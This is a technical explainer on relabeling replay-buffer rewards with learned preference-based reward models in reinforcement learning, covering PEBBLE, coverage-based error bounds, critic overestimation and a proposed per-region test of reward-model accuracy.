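# Reward model errors when stored experience is rescored

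## How stored experience is rescored with a learned reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (for a simulated robot, its joint angles and velocities), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that says how good the step was. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, usually a neural network. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

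$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of future rewards shrinks with delay. At 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula, but people can recognise good behaviour. Preference-based reinforcement learning therefore learns the reward from human judgments. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, and a network called the reward model learns from many such choices to predict a reward for any state and action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to deep networks. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored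 the rest.

The reward model also keeps changing as new judgments arrive during training. An agent that stores its past steps therefore ends up with rewards from several outdated versions of the model. Rescoring, which papers usually call relabeling, replaces all these rewards with the current model's predictions.

### From judged clips to rewards for single steps

Suppose a judge compares two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The reward model $\hat r_\psi$, where $\psi$ stands for the network's weights, scores every step, and the scores in each clip add up to a total. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale, converts the two totals into a probability that the judge prefers $\sigma^1$:

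$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Only the gap between the totals matters. A lead of 2 points gives 88 percent, whether the totals are 2 and 0 or 52 and 50. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts who wins. Training then adjusts $\psi$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all judged pairs:

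$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, y)} \Big[\, y \log P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + (1-y) \log P_\psi[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \,\Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the judge chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if the judge chose $\sigma^2$, and one half for a tie. Assigning 88 percent probability to the clip the judge chose adds about 0.13 to the loss, while assigning the same probability to the other clip adds about 2.13.

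Because the loss depends only on totals, it constrains the rewards of single steps only loosely. A 50-step clip with ten steps scored 1 and forty scored 0 has a total of 10, and so does a clip with every step scored 0.2. The reward model can credit a winning clip to the stride that won it, to the run-up, or to the whole clip evenly, with the same loss. More generally, adding any function $\delta(s,a)$ to the rewards leaves the loss unchanged if $\delta$ sums to the same amount over both clips of every judged pair. The simplest case is a constant. Christiano and colleagues note that "the position of the rewards is underdetermined" and normalise the predictions to zero mean and a fixed standard deviation. A more problematic case is a $\delta$ that is nonzero only in states that appear in no judged clip, and so never enters the loss.

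In practice the scores are less arbitrary than this suggests, because the same posture appears in many clips, some preferred and some rejected, and a single network has to score them all with shared weights. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) plotted learned rewards against the true ones and found them reasonably well aligned apart from their scale. But they plotted rewards along the path of a fully trained policy, which is a much easier test than the states an agent visited hours earlier in training.

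### Why the first systems kept no old experience

An on-policy method updates the policy from steps that the current policy has just produced, and then discards them. An off-policy method keeps its steps in a replay buffer and learns from them over and over, whichever past policy produced them. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy method behind most of the work described here, trains a second network called the critic. Its output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return after action $a$ in state $s$. For each stored transition $(s, a, r, s')$, training pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

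$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, and the policy then shifts towards actions with a high $Q$. (SAC also rewards the policy for staying random, a term left out here.)

The $r$ in that target is the reward stored in the buffer. If one stored step got its reward from the second version of the reward model and its neighbour from the seventh, the critic fits a blend of reward functions that matches no single version of the model. On-policy learning avoids the problem because it discards old steps along with their outdated rewards. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because they expected the reward function to change during training and wanted algorithms that could tolerate this. They used A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots, both of which are on-policy and need a lot of fresh experience.

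### PEBBLE and the line that rescores the buffer

PEBBLE, published in 2021, made off-policy learning workable with a changing reward model. *B-Pref* describes PEBBLE's two additions to the earlier method as unsupervised pre-training and relabeling.

1. The agent explores without any task reward for its first 10,000 steps or so. It earns a bonus of $\log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$, where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of state $s$ among the states seen so far. Unfamiliar states pay more, so the first clips differ enough to be worth comparing.
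2. At fixed intervals the agent draws pairs of clips from its stored experience and sends them to the judge. The answers go into a separate preference buffer. A common way to pick the pairs uses an ensemble, several reward models trained separately (usually three), and selects the pairs on which they disagree most.
3. The reward models train on the preference buffer with the cross-entropy loss.
4. The current reward model rescores the whole replay buffer: for every stored transition $i$, $r_i \leftarrow \hat r_\psi(s_i, a_i)$. States, actions and next states stay as they were. The exploration bonuses from step 1 disappear too.
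5. The agent goes back to acting. New steps enter the buffer with the current prediction as their reward, and the critic and policy train on random batches from the entire buffer until the next session with the judge.

Step 4 requires no new judgments or simulation. Once the budget of judgments runs out, the reward model stops changing, and its last set of scores stays in place for the rest of the run.

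Lee and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much step 4, rescoring, contributes. They compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, an on-policy version of the older recipe, and gave both the same pre-training and the same way of choosing clips. PEBBLE performed better in most environments, by large margins on robotic manipulation, but the two learners differ in much more than their treatment of old rewards. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests rescoring more directly, using a method that puts low-quality transitions into the buffer with a reward of zero. In one ablation on a walking task, those zeros stayed frozen throughout training while the reward model kept improving, and performance suffered. The paper suggests that rescoring probably helps by letting the initial bias fade. Frozen zeros are a cruder error than the slightly outdated predictions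 that an ordinary PEBBLE run would accumulate without rescoring, so the result is better evidence that rescoring helps than of how much it usually helps.

Rescoring has nonetheless become routine. The same paper calls it a core feature of PEBBLE and three successors, RUNE, SURF and MRN. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model in place of the human judge. It still rescores every stored transition after each update, so that all rewards in the buffer come from the same model.

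Rescoring the whole buffer makes its rewards consistent, but they can still be wrong. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran PEBBLE on a simulated two-legged walker with different numbers of comparisons and measured the final return by the true reward. PEBBLE reached about 205 with 60 comparisons, 389 with 100 and 571 with 150, while SAC with the true reward reached 949. PEBBLE rescored its whole buffer in all three cases, so most of the remaining gap presumably comes from errors in the reward model rather than outdated labels. Results varied widely across the five runs (a standard deviation of 163 at 100 comparisons), but the return rose with the number of comparisons, as one would expect. A script made the comparisons using the true reward, as is usual in this literature, so human error played no part.

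### Labelling a fixed dataset

The offline version drops steps 1 and 5. The agent learns from an offline dataset, a fixed collection of past behaviour, and never acts in the environment during training. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) cut clips out of such a dataset, collected judgments on a few pairs of clips, and fitted a reward model to those judgments. They then used the model to label every transition with a reward and ran an ordinary offline learning algorithm on the labelled data.

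One of their datasets records a ball moving between random goals in a small maze, with 1 million transitions in all. The reward model learned from only 15 comparisons, 5 chosen at random and 10 picked by ensemble disagreement. It then assigned rewards to all million transitions, and the resulting policy came close to one trained on the true reward. In a larger maze, 15 comparisons were not enough. The researchers suspect that comparing clips suits a task poorly when the destination matters more than the path. However, comparisons from real people worked well there in a pilot with six participants. The best method scored 122.6, against 134.6 for the true reward, with a pool of 100 comparisons per person to choose from.

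These mazes are a fair test of the labels because a policy trained with every reward set to zero does far worse in them, which is not true of many standard offline datasets. But 15 answers are enough only because the state is four numbers (position and velocity) and the true reward rises smoothly towards one fixed spot, which leaves the network little room for error.

The procedure has hardly changed since. *PrefMoE* (2026) proposes a different reward model, but in its experiments it still fits the model to human comparisons, relabels all transitions in the dataset, and trains a policy on the result with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline method. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also reviews alternative methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. These methods have no explicit reward model, so they do not rescore stored experience.

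In online training, later feedback from the judge may still correct a bad score. In the basic offline method, the reward model scores the stored experience once, and the policy trains on those scores, including any errors.

### What people judged, what the policy visits, what the buffer holds

Rescoring involves three sets of states. The reward model trains on the judged clips in the preference buffer, the critic trains on all stored experience, and the agent's performance depends on the states its current policy visits. These sets have different distributions, so a reward model can be accurate on one and inaccurate on another.

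The walker's early flailing on the ground is off-policy, because those states are stored but the current policy, which walks, rarely or never reaches them. They are also supported if the flailing appeared in the first judged clips, because the preference buffer then contains similar states. A half-stumble from the middle of training may be off-policy and unsupported, if no judge saw anything like it. A new gait that emerged since the last session is on-policy and unsupported. Rescoring assigns rewards to all of these states in the same way.

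In Hu and colleagues' experiments, clips are 50 steps long, so each comparison covers at most 100 steps, and 100 comparisons cover at most 10,000. On the walker task, the judge makes 10 comparisons every 20,000 steps, so the tenth and last session comes at around step 190,000. The table gives the same calculations for their other tasks. These calculations assume that the first session comes right after pre-training and that the buffer discards nothing.

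| Task | Comparisons | Steps in judged clips, at most | Steps stored at the last session, about | Judged share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, cheetah | 100 | 10,000 | 190,000 | 5% |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | 100,000 | 280,000 | 36% |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 200,000 | 390,000 | 51% |
| Drawer-open, door-open | 3,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 60% |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

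The true shares of steps that appear in judged clips are lower, because clips overlap and training continues after the last session. If the walker trains until 500,000 steps, its share falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. Appearing in a judged clip also doesn't determine a step's reward. Even in the humanoid row, there is only one judgment for every 100 steps, and it compares the total rewards of two clips.

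*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses a vision-language model as the judge, describes a buffer that gains one trajectory per training iteration and so covers an increasingly broad range of policy behaviour. The learner keeps reusing all of it. Hu and colleagues choose the clips to ask about from a separate buffer, whose size they list as 100. If that means 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps, the usual episode length for these walking tasks, then by the last session on the walker almost half of the stored steps are too old to be asked about, though the reward model still rescores them.

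The current policy also visits only a small part of the buffer. Hu and colleagues approximate this part with the 10 most recent trajectories, which on the same assumption contain about 10,000 steps, or another 5 percent of the walker's buffer. They found that the clips PEBBLE selects for judging are mostly unlikely under the current policy, a mismatch they call query-policy misalignment, so the judged and recent parts may overlap little. In that case, close to 90 percent of the buffer at that point is experience that nobody judged and the policy no longer produces. The critic draws its batches of 1,024 steps uniformly from the whole buffer, so around 50 steps in each batch come from judged clips, and the reward model has to extrapolate the rewards of the other 970 or so.

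## How a wrong reward becomes a wrong value

Some of these extrapolated rewards will be wrong, and how much this matters depends on where the errors are. A small error can ruin a policy's value estimate if it occurs at every step the policy takes, but even a huge error may do no harm if it is in a state that no policy would return to.

### The return error of a fixed policy

For one fixed policy the relation is exact. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $r$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return under the learned reward $\hat r$. The policy visits the same states whichever function scores them, so the two returns differ only in the rewards along the way:

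$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t) - r(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing them by that total gives a probability distribution over state-action pairs, the discounted occupancy:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

It measures how often the policy visits each pair, with early visits counting more. The return error is then the mean reward error over the visited pairs, divided by $1-\gamma$:

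$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\big]$$

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) proves a more general identity for a learned model that predicts both the next state and the reward. The formula above is the case where the predicted next states are correct, as in a replay buffer, which records the actual ones. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, and a mean error of 0.01 per step shifts the return by 1.

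A return adds up the reward model's errors at each step, so overrated and underrated steps can cancel. A constant error accumulates, but it does not change the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length. For example, a reward model that adds 0.2 to every step raises the return of every 100-step episode by 20. If a fall ends the episode, the constant bonus rewards the agent for staying upright, whatever else it does.

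### From training error to return error

The identity needs the error on the states that the policy visits, but the reward model learns from the steps in the preference buffer. Call the distribution of those steps $\mu$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean absolute reward error on them. The link between the two distributions is a coverage ratio:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses the same ratio, with a whole offline dataset in place of the judged steps, under its usual name, the concentrability coefficient. No pair counts more than $C$ times as heavily for the policy as it did in training, so the mean error cannot grow by more than that factor:

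$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \frac{C\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a training error of 0.01, a coverage ratio of 50 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the return error can reach $50 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 50$, on a scale of 100. This can happen in a simple but unlucky case. Suppose crouching makes up 2 percent of the judged steps, the reward model overrates each crouching step by 0.5, and every other prediction is perfect. The training error is then 0.01. If a policy always crouches, the model overrates every step by 0.5, so the policy's estimated return is 50 too high.

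Choosing a policy by its learned return can double the effect of reward errors, because the reward model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. The bound in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) on the gap to the best policy therefore includes the term $2\epsilon_{\text{reward}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the reward error per step. If the coverage ratio is 50 for both policies in the example, the bound on the gap is 100 out of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

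If the policy visits even one pair that never appears in a judged clip, $C$ is infinite and the training error implies no bound. The function $\delta$ from the previous section is an example, since it changes the rewards of unjudged states without changing the loss. Capping the reward model's output still limits the error, but only to the width of the possible range.

A large buffer doesn't fix this, because a million unjudged transitions add nothing to $\mu$. Missing transitions cause a separate problem even when the rewards are correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that no algorithm learning from a fixed dataset can guarantee a better policy than the one that collected the data if the optimal policy's coverage ratio is infinite.

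### Coverage when people judge only pairs

The value of 0.01 for $\varepsilon$ was an assumption, and in practice nobody observes it. People compare clips, so the data constrain only the difference between two totals. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coverage coefficient for exactly this kind of data. For a trajectory $\tau$, write $e_r(\tau) = r^\star(\tau) - r(\tau)$ for the amount by which a candidate reward function $r$ underrates it. The coefficient for a target policy $\pi$, relative to a reference distribution of trajectories, is

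$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0 \sim \pi,\, \tau^1 \sim \text{ref}}\big[e_r(\tau^0) - e_r(\tau^1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(\tau^0,\tau^1) \sim \text{data}}\big[(e_r(\tau^0) - e_r(\tau^1))^2\big]}}\right\}$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of reward functions that the model could represent. The denominator is the typical error in the difference between two judged trajectories, and the numerator is the error in the difference between the target policy and the reference. If the typical error on judged pairs is 0.5 and the coefficient is 10, the reward model can underrate the target policy by up to 5 points relative to the reference. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) restates the formula for language models, where a response takes the place of a trajectory.

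The reference is needed because comparisons cannot determine the total reward of a single trajectory. The coefficient concerns only how badly the model may underrate a good policy. To guard against overrating bad policies, Zhan and colleagues use a form of pessimism, planning for the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons.

The coefficient depends heavily on $\mathcal{G}$, the set of possible reward functions. If the set contains only a few smooth functions, an error on the target policy's path must also affect judged pairs, and the coefficient stays small. For an arbitrary reward function over whole trajectories, the general upper limit on the coefficient is the ratio of trajectory probabilities under the two policies. If the target policy takes an action at each of 50 steps that the data-collecting policy took half as often, the ratio is $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$.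 Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds that separate this problem from ordinary offline learning, where every stored step comes with its true reward. Good coverage of single steps is enough for ordinary offline learning, but may not be enough when people judge whole trajectories.

### A bound for the critic

So far the value has been an exact sum. The agent has only the critic's estimate of it, which adds an error of its own. Hu and colleagues combine the two in an appendix. Let $Q^\pi_r$ be the exact value function of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ the exact one under the learned reward, and $\hat Q$ the critic's output. They assume that on the pairs the policy visits, the mean absolute reward error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the mean absolute gap between $\hat Q$ and $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ is at most $\alpha$. Then

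$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big|Q^\pi_r - \hat Q\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an error on the policy's own states, so no coverage ratio appears. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 2$, the critic is off by at most 3 on average.

The proof unrolls the Bellman equation. At any pair, the value error is at most the reward error there plus $\gamma$ times the expected value error at the next pair. Averaging over $d^\pi$ gives

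$$x \le \varepsilon + \gamma x'$$

where $x$ is the mean value error over the visited pairs and $x'$ the mean over the pairs that come one step later. Hu and colleagues then treat $x'$ as if it were $x$. Repeating the step gives $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, which sums to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

That substitution requires a condition that the paper leaves out. The distribution $d^\pi$ must be stationary under the policy, meaning that if a pair is drawn from it and the policy takes one more step, the new pair follows the same distribution. The discounted occupancy is generally not stationary, because it gives more weight to early steps. Suppose an agent moves through a long chain of states without repeating any, and the only wrong reward is 500 steps after the start. Each of the 501 pairs up to that point contributes $\varepsilon$ to the average value error, for a total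 of $501\varepsilon$, which is about five times the formula's bound at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The gap is easy to close for many tasks. The bound also holds if $d^\pi$ weights every step of a fixed-length episode equally and values count only the rewards up to the end of the episode. A robot walking with a steady gait is already close to a stationary distribution. The choice of weights matters more for a one-off sequence such as opening a door. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuition for their method rather than a tight result, and it is adequate for that purpose.

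The bound's larger limitation is that both assumptions cover only pairs that the current policy visits, while the critic also trains on older steps from the replay buffer. However much the reward model overrates the walker's early flailing, $\varepsilon$ stays the same, because the current policy no longer flails. But the critic uses the same network weights for all steps, so a large error on the old ones can spoil its estimates on the policy's own path. The bound assumes those estimates are good by fixing $\alpha$.

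The bound also applies to only one policy, and the next update changes the policy. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds how much such a change can affect the return. A policy that moves 10 percent of its occupancy to other pairs can gain or lose up to 10 points on the scale of 100. If the reward error is 0.5 on the new pairs and zero on the old ones, the move also adds 5 points of return error.

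### One overrated step in the buffer

Suppose the reward model scores the unjudged half-stumble from the previous section 0.5 too high. When this transition appears in a batch, the critic's target is also 0.5 too high, so the critic learns to overestimate the value of that action in that state.

SAC then updates the policy, using old states from the buffer as well as recent ones. This makes the policy more likely to choose the overrated action in the half-stumble state, even though the agent may not have visited that state for 100,000 steps.

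The target for the stored transition that led into the half-stumble contains $\gamma Q(s', a')$, where $s'$ is the half-stumble state and $a'$ is the action the current policy chooses there. If $a'$ is the overrated action, this target is 0.495 too high. The excess falls to 0.49 one step further back and to about 0.41 at 20 steps back. The policy update makes the overrated action more likely to be chosen, so the excess is more likely to spread to earlier transitions.

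Eventually the excess may reach a state that the current policy does visit. If the usual stride is worth 60 there and the action that leads towards the half-stumble is truly worth 59.8, an excess of 0.41 raises the critic's estimate of that action to 60.21, and the policy takes it. An error in an off-policy state has then changed behaviour on the policy's main path. In this example, each detour loses only 0.2 in true value, because the agent passes through the overrated state once.

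The total excess grows if the agent can repeat or hold an overrated state. If it can return to the half-stumble every 50 steps, the total is $0.5/(1 - 0.99^{50})$, or about 1.3. If it can hold that posture indefinitely, the total is 50. A static pose that the reward model slightly overrates is therefore more dangerous than a passing state that it overrates a lot.

SAC and TD3, a similar off-policy method, guard against noisy critics by training two and using the lower of their estimates in the target. This helps when the critics make different mistakes, but it doesn't remove errors in the reward, because both critics learn from the same stored rewards. More training doesn't remove them either. Random noise in a reward would average out over repeated visits, but a rescored step has the same wrong reward every time it is sampled until the reward model changes.

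In online training, the detour may lead to a correction while the budget of judgments lasts, because the agent now produces new half-stumbles that a judge can see. *OPRIDE* (2026), an offline method, instead limits how far the excess spreads. It lowers the discount factor for transitions whose value estimates vary most within a batch, on the assumption that their rewards are overestimated. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 100 to 10. It also makes the agent give less weight to real rewards that come late.

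### Why maximization finds the overestimates

Reward errors that average zero can be harmless for a policy fixed in advance, but they can cause overestimates when the estimates are used to choose between actions. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and each estimate is too high or too low by 2, independently and with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but picking the higher one selects the worse action a quarter of the time, when the better action is estimated at −1 and the worse one at 2. The true value of the chosen action averages 0.75 instead of 1, while its estimate averages 1.75, an overestimate of 1.

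The overestimate grows with the number of actions. If all actions are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10 estimates exceeds the truth by 1.54 on average, and the highest of 100 by 2.51. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. In terms of the return identity, the mean of $\hat r - r$ may be zero over the whole buffer, but training moves $d^\pi$ towards pairs where the difference is positive, so the mean error under the policy is no longer zero. A reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest estimate in every state and passes the inflated values back to earlier states, so the bias can accumulate.

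Ariq and Ahmad looked for this effect with learned simulators of two tasks, a running cheetah and a walker. They trained 45 policies per task, drew groups of 8 to 32, and picked the policy with the highest simulated return in each group. As the groups grew, the average shortfall from the truly best policy in the group rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale for the walker task, but fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001 for the cheetah task. The simulator ranked the cheetah policies almost perfectly, so choosing by simulated return caused little error.

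They also gave ten policies per task 500 further training steps against the frozen simulator. True returns fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker. These are large losses, since the original policies' returns ranged from about 40 to 116 for the cheetah and 24 to 171 for the walker. Simulated returns did not rise on average, so the policies got worse without the inflated scores expected from the optimizer's curse. The simulators predict movement as well as reward, so the experiment can't isolate reward errors, but it suggests that a stable predicted return is poor evidence that training on a learned model has done no harm.

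### A low training error can hide a bad optimum

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove two theorems about how bad the worst case can be when the reward model fits its data well. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. They measure the reward model's error as a mean over the data distribution, relative to the range of the true reward. Regret is how far the policy's true return falls below the best possible, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

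Their positive result is that a low enough error guarantees low regret when the data cover every state-action pair. A rough version follows from the coverage argument above. If every pair has a probability of at least $m$ in the data, $C$ is at most $1/m$, and the shortfall is at most $2\varepsilon/(m(1-\gamma))$. But with a million equally common pairs and $\gamma = 0.99$, this formula requires a training error below 0.00000005 to keep the shortfall under 10 points out of 100.

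The negative result applies when a policy has high regret and its state-action pairs together make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. There is then a reward model with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for which this bad policy is optimal. One such model copies the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, and gives all of those the maximum reward. The bad policy then earns the maximum at every step, so no policy can do better. If those pairs make up 0.5 percent of the data, the error is at most 0.005.

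The condition is easy to meet because large environments contain many bad policies, and a small set of judged clips can hardly cover them all. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training keeps the policy close to a reference policy, as is common for language models.

The theorem proves that such a reward model exists, but not that training will produce it. A network that shares its weights across states may be unable to single out exactly the pairs on one bad path. The theorem also requires the policy to be optimal for the learned reward, and an agent that learns from a finite buffer may never reach that optimum. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed reward model, whereas PEBBLE's changes during training. The result shows that a low average error is not a sufficient safety check, but it doesn't estimate how often rescoring fails in practice.

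### Measured overestimation in preference-based learning

Two related papers compare the critic's estimates with true returns in trained agents. One of them, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), introduced SEER, a method built on PEBBLE. The paper traces poor performance to two sources. A reward model trained on few judgments is inaccurate and misleads the critic. The critic also assigns unrealistic values to actions missing from the buffer, and these errors pass back to earlier states.

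SEER addresses both overconfident rewards and errors in the critic. Under the ordinary loss, the ideal gap between the total predicted rewards of a preferred and a rejected clip is infinite, which encourages overconfidence. SEER trains the preferred clip's probability towards $1-\lambda$ rather than 1, which makes the ideal gap $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, or 2.9 for $\lambda = 0.05$. To limit the critic's errors, SEER trains a second, conservative critic whose targets use only actions found in the buffer, and keeps the policy close to the actions that this critic scores highest.

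On the task of making a simulated cheetah run, the researchers averaged the critic's value estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average discounted return of the current policy. SEER's estimates were closer to the true values than those of SURF and MRN, two other extensions of PEBBLE, but the paper shows this only as curves. At NeurIPS 2025, Bai, Zhao and colleagues presented a closely related method under a new name in *STAR* and gave figures for the errors. SURF overestimated values by 32 percent, MRN by 25 percent and STAR by 7 percent. They report a 72 percent reduction, which matches the drop from 25 to 7.

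The same paper plots learned and true rewards over time, along the path of a policy trained with STAR, for the cheetah and for a robot arm opening a window. The learned reward follows the true one more closely with the softened labels than without them, but the paper gives no error figure comparable to the 7 percent. The plots cover only states that the trained policy visits, so they correspond to $\varepsilon$ in the critic bound and leave out the rest of the buffer.

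An ablation gives some idea of how the two sources compare, in terms of performance rather than error:

| Task | Both remedies | Conservative critic only | Softened labels only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run (return) | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window open (success, %) | 65.0 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
| Sweep into (success, %) | 81.2 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 41.6 |

On the cheetah task, the conservative critic alone adds 118 points and the softened labels alone add 88. Together they add 222, slightly more than the sum, as one might expect if they mostly repair different errors. The conservative critic contributes more on all three tasks.

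The conservative critic cannot correct an overrated step that is already in the buffer. Bai and colleagues prove that the conservative values never exceed the ordinary ones, a guarantee that covers actions the agent never tried, but both are computed from the same rewards. If the stored reward for the half-stumble is 0.5 too high, the conservative critic learns the inflated number too, because the action is in the buffer.

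The percentages also need some caution because the critic's estimate is in units of the learned reward, while the true value is in units of the real one, and comparisons between clips don't fix the learned reward's scale. Part of a 32 percent overestimate could therefore be a difference in scale, which would not change the policy's choices. Calculating the same policy's return under the learned reward would help separate the causes. The gap between the critic's estimate and this return is the critic's error, and the gap between this return and the true one comes from the reward model, including any difference in scale.

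## Measuring the error on stored states

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are pairs of clips that people judged but that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model predicts a higher total reward for the clip the judge chose, with ties counting as half. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy this way for language models, where each pair is two responses to the same prompt.

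Held-out comparisons usually come from the preference buffer, so they cover the same narrow set of states as the training data. In an invented example, the reward model ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly in the fifth of the replay buffer that the preference data covers, and 60 percent in the rest. If both clips of a pair always come from the same part, the accuracy over the whole buffer is $0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 60 = 66$ percent, but the held-out accuracy is still 90 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model is only slightly better than chance in four fifths of the buffer. More held-out pairs from the preference buffer would make the 90 percent estimate more precise without revealing the lower accuracy elsewhere.

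### Fresh judgments for each part of the buffer

A better test draws its clips from the replay buffer itself and keeps the results for different parts separate.

1. Sort the stored clips by age. The order of the buffer gives this for free, and a simple split puts the most recent trajectories on one side and everything older on the other.
2. Measure how far each clip is from the judged ones. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest step in the preference buffer, after rescaling the state variables so that none dominates. A classifier can do the same job where plain distances mean little. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained one to tell the steps used for reward learning from the steps a policy later visited. On a replay buffer, the classifier would separate judged steps from all other stored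 steps, and the ones it most confidently places outside the judged set are the unsupported ones.
3. In each part, draw random pairs of clips and ask the judge about them. These answers stay out of training until the test is over.
4. Draw a second set of pairs that match a clip from the part under test with a clip from the supported part.
5. Report each part's share of the buffer, its accuracy, and whether its errors run high or low.

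Step 4 uses mixed pairs because pairs from within one part can't reveal an error that the whole part shares. If the reward model scores every half-stumble 0.5 too high at each step, it can still rank half-stumbles against each other perfectly. The error only shows when a half-stumble is compared with something else. In a mixed pair, the stored clip counts as overrated if the reward model gives it the higher total but the judge chose the supported clip, and as underrated in the opposite case.

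The table extends the invented example. The last two columns count errors per 100 mixed pairs.

| Part of the buffer | Share | Accuracy within the part | Overrated | Underrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, supported | 12% | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Recent, supported | 8% | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Old, unsupported | 60% | 58% | 31 | 9 |
| Recent, unsupported | 20% | 66% | 14 | 16 |

Accuracy is similar on the two unsupported parts, but the errors differ. Scores on recent unsupported clips are noisy, with no clear bias in either direction. Scores on old unsupported clips are mostly too high, which is worse because maximizing the scores steers the policy towards overestimates.

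Such a test can require more comparisons than training did. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points at 60 percent accuracy and about 8 points at 90 percent. That is enough to tell 60 from 90 but not 60 from 70. Two sets of 50 pairs in each of four parts add up to 400 judgments, four times the 100 comparisons that Hu and colleagues allowed for training on the walker. A scripted judge can make the extra comparisons without any human effort. With human judges, it makes sense to merge the supported parts and use most of the judgments on the old unsupported one. The margins assume independent pairs, and reusing clips breaks that assumption. Tien and colleagues' test set has 1,770 comparisons, but they come from only 60 trajectories, each paired with every other.

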